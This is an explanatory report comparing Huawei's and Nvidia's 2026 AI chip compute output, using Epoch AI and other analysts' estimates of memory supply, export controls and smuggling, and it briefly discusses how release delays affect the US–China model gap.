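# Chinese AI chip output compared with Nvidia's, and whether unreleased American models hide a larger US lead

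## What is being compared, and in what units

Nvidia, an American company, is the largest seller of AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run AI models. Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics company, is the leading designer of AI chips in China, where US export controls keep out Nvidia's best products. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

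The models that Chinese companies release are much closer to the American ones than that. American models have ranked first since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score combining results from many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

A difference in compute (computing power) can be roughly converted into a delay in months. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 each year since 2018. At that rate, a developer with a twenty-fifth of the compute would reach any given size of training run a little over two years late. The seven-month lag is much shorter, which suggests at least one of three things: Chinese developers have more compute than Huawei's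 production suggests, they get more out of it, or the American models available to the public are weaker than the best ones American laboratories have.

### The parts of an AI chip

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package of several dies that goes into a server, so chip counts depend on which meaning is used. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced shipments of six million Blackwell-generation GPUs (Nvidia's name for its AI chips). Epoch AI points out that he counted the two dies in each package separately, so there were three million chips in the usual sense of finished packages.

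The logic die does the arithmetic, and how much it can do depends largely on how many transistors the factory can fit on it. Nvidia and Huawei now rely on very different factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes Nvidia's logic dies, and its process for Nvidia's new Rubin generation fits about 224 million transistors into each square millimetre. SMIC, the leading contract manufacturer in China, fits about 113 million with its best process in mass production, because export controls prevent it from getting the most advanced lithography machines. Huawei acknowledges this disadvantage. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech at a Huawei conference, Xu (2025) repeated an earlier statement that mainland China will lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time".

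High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic die and feeds it data. It consists of stacked ordinary memory dies, which provide a lot of capacity and a very wide connection in a small space. With slower memory, the arithmetic units are idle more of the time. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply Nvidia's HBM. In China, the memory maker CXMT and the smaller XMC are only beginning to make HBM in quantity.

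Packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries thousands of connections between them. A single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more speed put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, down from about 665 in the previous year's Ascend 910C, which also had two. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yield, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect and SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's. A chip needs all of these parts, so a shortage of memory limits the number of finished chips, however many logic dies are available.

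### Number formats and the H100-equivalent

Chip makers state speed in operations per second. One teraFLOPS is a trillion operations per second, and one petaFLOPS is a thousand teraFLOPS. The figure means little without the number format. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so the same chip can process more of them each second.

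The Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022, is the chip others are usually compared with. Nvidia's specification table lists its speed as 1,979 teraFLOPS in FP16 and twice that, 3,958, in FP8. Both figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros when they make up half of the values in a calculation. Most work does not meet that condition, so analysts halve the figures to get the "dense" speeds of 989 teraFLOPS in FP16 and 1,979 in FP8.

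The gain from a shorter format also differs from chip to chip. According to Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference*, the Blackwell Ultra chip reaches 15 petaFLOPS in FP4, three times its speed in FP8, which implies 5 petaFLOPS in FP8. Xu says the Ascend 950 delivers 2 petaFLOPS in FP4 and 1 in FP8. Nvidia's chip is therefore 7.5 times as fast as Huawei's in FP4 but 5 times as fast in FP8, so the size of the gap depends on the format used for the comparison. Real gains also tend to be smaller than stated ones. In a standard training test, 512 Blackwell Ultra chips working in FP4 finished 1.9 times as fast as 512 older Blackwell chips had in FP8.

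To add up chips of different kinds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the on-paper speed of one H100. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 teraFLOPS. For the Ascend 950:

1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.51

Two Ascend 950s count as about one H100. The older Ascend 910C does not support FP8, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 speed by 989 instead. Huawei rates a cluster of 384 of these chips at 300 petaFLOPS, or about 780 teraFLOPS each, which comes to 0.79 H100e. The newer 950 therefore counts for less than the older 910C. McGuire noticed the same drop on a similar measure and read it as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make the more powerful design.

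| Chip | Dense speed used (teraFLOPS) | H100e | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 (FP8) | 1 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 5,000 (FP8) | 2.5 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 (FP16) | 0.79 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,000 (FP8) | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 (FP8) | 0.51 | 4 |

The last column lists memory bandwidth because the H100-equivalent doesn't account for it. The two versions of the Ascend 950 share a logic die and so get the same score, but the 950DT moves data two and a half times as fast as the 950PR. That makes a large difference in running a model. Processing the user's prompt is mostly arithmetic, but generating the answer requires reading the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. For generating answers, a 950DT may be closer to a whole H100 than to half of one.

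The unit also leaves out software and networking, which probably overstates Huawei's performance because its programming tools are far less mature than Nvidia's. McGuire cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with 79% on paper. For some Chinese chips, even the speed on paper is uncertain. Epoch AI counts the Siyuan 590, from Huawei's smaller rival Cambricon, as 0.26 H100e based on a reported speed in an 8-bit format, but a reported FP16 speed for the same chip would give 0.35.

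### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A company's share of the AI chips sold in China is measured in units, and it can rise simply because a competitor has left. Cambricon sold about 25,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024 and about 110,000 in 2025, the year the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China. At 0.26 H100e each, the 110,000 chips come to about 29,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the main chip designers together sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025.

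Compute output is the combined computing power of all the AI chips that a company or country makes in a year, calculated as the number of chips multiplied by their average speed. Nvidia's output is 25 times Huawei's, because Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips and they are on average about a seventh as fast. This figure covers only those two companies. Google, Amazon and AMD add to the American total, and Cambricon and several others add to the Chinese total.

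Compute stock is the combined computing power of the chips installed at a given time. Each year's output adds to it, and old chips drop out after perhaps three to six years. Much of the stock is new. According to Epoch AI's figures, about half of all the AI compute sold up to the end of 2025 was sold that year, and Nvidia alone is on course to sell more in 2026 than the whole industry had sold before then. China's stock includes many Nvidia chips, because versions made for the Chinese market brought in around 15% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue while exporting them was legal.

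Accessible compute is what a country's developers can use, whether the chips are made domestically, imported, smuggled or rented abroad. It can be much larger than domestic output. Chinese companies could legally rent American chips that they were not allowed to own, at least until November 2026, when a US rule began to require licences for the chips in many of the data centers that serve them. Imports could matter even more. McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China three million H200s (H100s with more and faster memory) in 2026. That would be about 3 million H100e, over three times Huawei's estimated output for the year and more than McGuire expected China to make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Of the four quantities, accessible compute most directly affects how good Chinese models can be, and it is the hardest to measure.

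### The export controls that matter here

- **October 7, 2022.** The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rule covered any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product. Nvidia responded with slower versions for China, the A800 and H800.
- **October 2023.** New rules stopped sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia replaced them with the much weaker H20.
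- **December 2, 2024.** The department extended the controls to HBM, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* sets out. Chinese firms had stockpiled millions of stacks beforehand.
- **April 2025.** The US government blocked the H20. It had allowed sales again by the end of the year, but by then Beijing was refusing the imports.
- **December 8, 2025.** President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The rule that followed, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15, 2026. BIS is the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls. It now considers licences case by case,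 and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.

### The public gap and the actual gap

The public gap is the time between the release of an American model and that of the first Chinese model to match it. Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an average of these gaps. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index instead compared performance and found the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, as reported in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Converting that difference into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. More recently, Ahmed (2026) raised the possibility of a gap of up to nine months in a news analysis, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

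The actual gap is the same interval, counted from when each side first had such a model internally. The two gaps can differ because of the release delay, which is the time between a model being ready for use inside the laboratory and its public release. Suppose an American laboratory has a model ready in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese laboratory has an equally good one ready in September and releases it in October. The public gap is six months and the actual gap is eight. If both laboratories had waited three months, the two gaps would have been equal, so an American delay makes the actual gap larger than the public one only by the amount it exceeds the Chinese delay. Delays of some months do happen. According to the dates in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, but customers could not use it until April 16, 2025.

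Some observers think the actual gap is much larger than the public one, because American labs now wait longer than Chinese labs to release their strongest models. Others think it is about the same or even smaller, because Chinese labs also hold models back or because public comparisons already overstate the American lead.

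## The estimate that Huawei makes a few percent of Nvidia's compute

Huawei does not disclose how many AI chips it makes, so analysts infer the number from the supply of parts. For its September 2026 estimate, Epoch AI listed the kinds of memory Huawei could get, worked out how many chips each could supply, and converted those chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). That gave 1.5 million chips and about 880,000 H100e for 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips and 23 million H100e for Nvidia.

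### Why memory sets the limit

In September 2025, analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis argued that HBM was limiting Huawei's production (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). They estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and that SMIC would make enough dies that year for a million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs. But they expected Huawei to have only enough HBM to finish 805,000 chips in 2025.

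Nearly all the memory Huawei had was foreign. Patel and colleagues counted 13 million stacks of HBM that Chinese buyers had obtained, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped about seven million of those in December 2024, between the announcement of the US controls on HBM on the 2nd and the deadline for full compliance on the 31st. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could make more than five million with unlimited memory.

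HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* lists three ingredients: the memory dies, a base die underneath them, and the packaging that joins the stack. CXMT is strong in memory dies. According to Patel and colleagues, its ordinary memory is only a couple of years behind that of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, but in 2025 CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its production lines to HBM. They also noted that Beijing, in trade talks, had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but had not asked for lithography machines or access to TSMC. They took this as a sign that Chinese officials see the same bottleneck.

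Prices in 2026 suggest that the shortage has worsened. According to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), Huawei raised its quoted price for the Ascend 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) in September, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI had assumed, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra offers 3.4 times as much FP4 compute per dollar. At the price Reuters reported, it offers about six times as much.

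Logic dies could still become a tighter limit than memory. The technology site Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the bank JP Morgan that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from a wafer at SMIC to a packaged chip, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. At that pace, wafers that SMIC starts after April add nothing to that year's output. SMIC also gets far fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does. Epoch AI assumes that memory is the limit through 2028, but treats its figures for Chinese production as upper bounds in case logic or packaging runs short first.

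### From memory to 1.5 million chips

Half of the chips in the estimate, 750,000, are 950PRs, which probably contain no HBM. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and describes it as a kind of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory, for two reasons. The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, and in a purported photograph of the chip the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM. At the start of 2026, CXMT was already making large quantities of LPDDR but very little HBM. The 750,000 figure comes from a press report of Huawei's shipment plans, and Epoch AI judged that CXMT could supply the memory for that many chips.

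Epoch AI's figure of 430,000 910Cs with foreign HBM is based mainly on how much stockpiled memory Huawei has left. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stockpiled stacks, or 10.4 million. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips used 6.1 million stacks, or 7.6 million if a fifth of the memory is lost when packages fail. That leaves about 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses at the same rate. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 because it assumes that HBM smuggled into China in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs, leaving more of the stockpile for 2026.

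The remaining stockpile can't be used for the 950DT, which needs faster memory in larger stacks. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC is enough for 240,000 of these chips. It starts with a SemiAnalysis forecast of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM and assigns 75% of the resulting memory to Huawei. It then adds a tenth as much for XMC's output, all of which it assigns to Huawei. Epoch AI also assumes that CXMT reaches the forecast wafer rates only at the end of each year, and that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these last two assumptions reduce the 2026 figure by three quarters.

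Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips amounts to about a million memory stacks in finished chips, at four per 950DT. That is half of what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce. Their forecast a year earlier was for a similar number of chips, 250,000 to 300,000, but those were 910Cs, which have eight stacks each. Some of the difference in stacks is memory that goes to other chip designers or is lost in packaging.

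Smuggled HBM accounts for another 80,000 950DTs, which brings the total to 1.5 million.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
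| All Huawei | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| All Nvidia | | 5,900,000 | 3.9 | 23,000,000 |

A third of Huawei's chips use foreign memory, but they account for 43% of its compute because the 910C has higher rated performance. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out during 2026, so Huawei could not repeat that part of its output in 2027 without more smuggling.

The total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Epoch AI cites, that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This is weaker support than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total also comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship, and only the other half is a separate check.

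### From chips to a share of Nvidia's output

The conversion has only two terms, one for the Ascend 950s and one for the 910Cs:

1,070,000 × 0.505 + 430,000 × 0.789 ≈ 880,000 H100e

Huawei's share of Nvidia's output is then:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and each is on average 6.6 times as fast, so Nvidia produces about 26 times as much compute. Epoch AI rounds this to 25.

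The performance factor depends on Nvidia's product mix. A Blackwell Ultra counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the average can be 3.9 only if many of the 5.9 million chips are from the faster Rubin generation, which was due in the second half of 2026. If none of the 5.9 million were Rubins, Nvidia's output would be about 15 million H100e and Huawei's share would be close to 6%. That is also the highest share Epoch AI gets using the extremes of its confidence intervals.

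### McGuire's earlier estimate

McGuire reached similar percentages in December 2025 by a simpler method. He multiplied the number of chips he assumed each company would make by the speeds in its published roadmap. In his best-known figures, Huawei would produce 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These come from the more generous of two scenarios, which he meant as an upper limit on what Huawei could plausibly produce.

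| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's share of Nvidia's compute, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share is under 3% in 2026 and falls to 1% by 2027. The share falls in both scenarios even though Huawei at least doubles its chip production each year, because McGuire assumed that Nvidia would increase its own production by half each year and replace most of its range with much faster chips.

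McGuire's aggressive case for 2025, 800,000 chips, now looks typical. He described it as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had forecast 805,000 three months earlier, and Epoch AI now estimates about 800,000. For 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between McGuire's two cases. Huawei has therefore done better than McGuire thought likely, but its compute as a share of Nvidia's is still within the range he gave.

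The two estimates also measure speed differently, but this has little effect on the result. McGuire used total processing performance, the measure in the US export rules, and unlike Epoch AI did not count FP8 performance. The estimates agree, but they are not fully independent, because both rely on Huawei's own specifications and the standard count of Huawei's chips in 2025 comes mainly from SemiAnalysis.

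### What is measured and what is assumed

The figures for Nvidia are the firmest. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI chips and related hardware every quarter, and its chief executive has given totals for the chips it has shipped. Epoch AI checked its method, which divides revenue by estimated prices, against those totals. The method gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, about 15% less than the three million Nvidia disclosed, and 4.3 million chips of the previous generation, slightly more than Nvidia's total of four million. The 5.9 million for 2026 is a forecast that depends on how much HBM the world's memory makers produce and on an assumption that Nvidia gets 52% of it. If the forecast for Nvidia's compute were wrong by 15% in either direction, Huawei's share would be between 3.3% and 4.5%.

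Huawei and Nvidia both publish the speeds of their chips, but these are claims about peak performance. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

Huawei's chip counts come from analysts and news reports, and they vary widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department gave 200,000, a figure that may cover only chips made entirely in China. The research firm Bernstein gave 700,000 and SemiAnalysis 805,000. Epoch AI chose a number close to SemiAnalysis's because SemiAnalysis explained its reasoning in much more detail.

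Several of the other inputs are closer to guesses. For example, no document shows that Huawei received 80% of the stockpiled HBM, and the result is sensitive to that number because Epoch AI subtracts one large quantity from another. Raising or lowering it by ten percentage points would add or remove about 130,000 910Cs, or roughly 100,000 H100e. If Huawei had received the entire stockpile, its compute in 2026 would rise from 3.8% of Nvidia's to about 4.7%.

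Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM has since become more doubtful. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relays a Korean report in which an industry source says that CXMT keeps postponing mass production of HBM3, the generation the 950DT requires, and is unlikely to start this year. Downing (2026) wrote on November 25 in *China's memory giants have a record year* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without saying who made it. An earlier press report, relayed on the industry forum SemiWiki, is weak evidence for the same doubt. It put Huawei's production goal for the 950DT at about 100,000, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure.

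None of this changes the 2026 total much. Without the 240,000 chips that use Chinese HBM, Huawei would still have about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3% of Nvidia's output. A delay at CXMT matters more for later years, when Chinese HBM is supposed to replace the stockpile.

Smuggling is the least certain input. Epoch AI calls its figure "highly speculative" and says to treat it as a scenario. The estimate is based on the monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products. Their revenue rose sharply at times, and analysts suspect the increases came from selling restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI counts all revenue above a normal level as smuggling, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte to estimate the amount of memory, and assigns 80% of that to Huawei.

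The price was reasonable for 2025 but is probably much too low for 2026. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites an investigation by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said that one unit of HBM3E, a newer generation, now costs about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack of 24 or 36 gigabytes, that is between $110 and $170 per gigabyte. A distributor earlier in the chain would receive less than the final buyer pays. But if distributors' prices have risen nearly as much, the same revenue corresponds to far less memory, and the estimate of 80,000 chips with smuggled HBM should be reduced in proportion.

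The method could also miss a lot of smuggling, because it covers only two companies. Patel and colleagues thought that the CoAsia and Faraday trade had stopped in 2025, after they exposed it, and that other routes might exist. The Information described one in which a chip design firm makes processors too weak for the export rules to cover, and packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, keep the memory and throw away the processors. Many memory stacks crack or warp in the process. The Information could not establish how much memory moves this way. Samsung and SK Hynix told it that they follow the export rules.

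Smuggled HBM accounts for about 160,000 of Huawei's 880,000 H100e. Of these, 40,000 are in the 950DTs and 120,000 are in 910Cs that Huawei can make because smuggled HBM let it save part of its stockpile. With no smuggling, Huawei's compute would be about 3.1% of Nvidia's. With three times as much smuggled HBM as Epoch AI assumes, it would be about 5.2%. To reach 10%, Huawei would need about ten times the amount Epoch AI assumes.

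### Output on Chinese HBM alone

Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could make if CXMT and XMC were its only sources of memory. Huawei's output would then be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and about 1% in 2028. In 2028, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100e and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Nvidia's lead is more than twentyfold.

When memory limits production, a company's output is the amount of usable HBM it has multiplied by the compute it gets out of each gigabyte. The gap between the two companies therefore splits into two factors:

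| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's usable HBM, as a multiple of Huawei's | 73 | 11 |
| Nvidia's compute per gigabyte, as a multiple of Huawei's | 2.7 | 9 |
| Nvidia's compute output, as a multiple of Huawei's | about 200 | about 100 |

The HBM gap comes from the number of wafers and the share of them that become working memory in finished chips. It narrows quickly because CXMT is starting from almost nothing and its yields should improve with practice.

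The gap in compute per gigabyte widens because Nvidia's logic dies are improving faster. The version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 has 96 gigabytes for half an H100e, so Huawei uses about 190 gigabytes of HBM for every H100e it produces. Nvidia uses about 70. By 2028, most of Nvidia's production should consist of Rubin Ultra, a faster version of Rubin. As China's memory makers catch up, the slowness of Huawei's chips becomes the larger part of the problem. (If one counts memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, the gap is much smaller in both years.)

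The factor of nine is uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory Rubin Ultra will have. Early reports said 1 terabyte per chip, and more recent ones mention configurations with as little as 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. In a model where HBM also limits Nvidia, the same supply of memory would make only a quarter as many Rubin Ultras if each had 1 terabyte, and Nvidia's lead on this measure could fall from a hundredfold to around twenty-fivefold.

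The 1% also leaves out chips without HBM, such as the 950PR, so it doesn't cover everything Huawei will make. In 2026 the 950PR supplies three times as much compute as the 950DTs that use Chinese HBM. Together they supply about 500,000 H100e, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output, using memory that China can probably make for itself. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap that it plans to keep using slower memory in later generations, but notes that a severe enough shortage could change its plans.

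Huawei also doesn't seem to be planning to rely on Chinese HBM. According to Stan's account of The Information's report, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find that memory themselves.

### More smuggling and more Chinese memory

In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese manufacturers. This raises its output from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. The HBM would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. At the prices the Shenzhen broker quoted, it would cost several hundred billion dollars.

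The other scenario assumes that China builds memory factories very quickly. Some analysts expect Chinese companies to be able to start 1.4 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030. Epoch AI assumed two million, with 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. On a rough calculation, Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026, but only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably make more by 2030.

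This second calculation is much less reliable than the estimate for 2026. It depends on the speed and memory capacity of the Ascend 980, which Huawei has not published. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei would keep doubling the speed of its chips each generation and that the 980 would have 384 gigabytes of HBM. If Huawei put less memory on each chip, the same supply of HBM would be enough for more chips, up to the number of logic dies SMIC could make.

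### Huawei's roadmap and LogicFolding

Huawei's roadmap from September 2025 has a new generation of chips each year, with the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028, each twice as fast as the one before. Only a small part of this fourfold gain can come from a better manufacturing process, because Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, which the 970 will probably use, to fit about 20% more transistors into the same area. The rest has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both raise the risk of defects.

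Huawei presented a faster version of the plan in September 2026. The company now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, partly by redesigning its chips for shorter number formats, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work. Estimates of compute in FP8 will not include all of that gain, but developers who run models in FP4 will benefit from it.

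Nvidia is also improving its chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage per chip to grow from about sevenfold to about 17.5-fold in 2027, and thinks Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips in each system. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. This can help developers use the chips more efficiently, but it does not increase the number of chips Huawei can make. Even in McGuire's aggressive case, Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would build almost 300,000 of its racks.

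For the longer term, Huawei is developing LogicFolding, which splits a circuit across two or more logic dies and bonds them on top of each other. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit above each square millimetre, and signals travel a shorter distance. Huawei hopes to use this method to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, which is several generations beyond what SMIC can make directly. It is starting with phone chips, and says the first, in 2026, has 54% more transistors for its area than the previous one.

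AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are much larger. Epoch AI's example assumes that 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. If defects were equally common on an 800-square-millimetre die, only 12% would work. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would be usable, compared with 1–2% of the large ones, even before bonding failures. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid some of this waste, but would not make large dies easier to produce. AI chips also give off far more heat, which is difficult to remove from the middle of a stack. The first Ascend with LogicFolding is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly also use stacked logic, with dies made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process.

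## The case that Chinese output is larger or rising faster

Nvidia is the most prominent company arguing that Huawei is a serious rival to it. In 2025, while lobbying the Trump administration to let it sell advanced chips to China, Nvidia gave US officials a report on Huawei, which The Wire China has since reviewed. Nvidia estimated that Huawei would sell a million AI chips that year. It warned that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand".

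Jensen Huang has also publicly called Nvidia's Chinese competitors "giants" and said that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports his complaint that US policy forced Nvidia to hand Huawei a $50 billion market.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in making Huawei look strong, because that weakens the case for keeping Nvidia out of China. Its report compiled figures from SemiAnalysis, think tanks and banks without any modelling of its own, and did not account for the difference in performance between the two companies' chips. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, told The Wire China that even a stockpile of two to three million chips is "tiny". By his count, the United States will have produced the equivalent of more than 60 million Ascend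 910Cs in 2025 and 2026. Some of Nvidia's critics also have prior commitments. McGuire, for example, helped design the export controls as a government official. Other evidence for a stronger Huawei is better than Nvidia's report.

### Forecasts that ran low

Several of the best-known forecasts for 2025 were far too low. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a reported Huawei target of 400,000. The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in China that year, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

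The last column below shows the share of Nvidia's compute that each figure would represent. McGuire cites reporting that 80% of Nvidia's chips in 2025 were Blackwells and the rest were from the previous generation. At 2.5 H100e for each Blackwell and one for each older chip, Nvidia's 4.5 million chips come to about 10 million H100e. Counting every Huawei chip as a 910C keeps the calculation simple but slightly overstates Huawei's share.

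| Source of the figure | Huawei chips in 2025 | Share of Nvidia's compute |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | 1.6% |
| Huawei's reported target | 400,000 | 3.2% |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 5.5% |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | 6.4% |
| IDC, after the event | 812,000 | 6.4% |
| Nvidia's report | 1,000,000 | 7.9% |

Nvidia's figure was about a quarter too high, but it was much closer to the actual number than the Commerce Department's. Not every outside forecast was low. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei could make about 750,000 advanced chips, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

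McGuire's view that 800,000 was a very aggressive assumption seems to rest partly on confusing forecasts for two different years. He says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but that is close to what Patel and colleagues expected for 2026.

Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 has turned out worse. They expected Huawei's output to fall unless it got more foreign HBM, but IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026 alone, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The forecast was probably wrong because Huawei's stockpile of HBM seems to have lasted longer than they expected, and because Huawei began shipping the 950PR, which probably uses none. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for running leading models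 on a large scale.

To reach Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for the whole of 2026, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 60% more than IDC counted in the first. Its shipments rose by a similar proportion in 2025, from a little over 300,000 chips in the first half to about 500,000 in the second.

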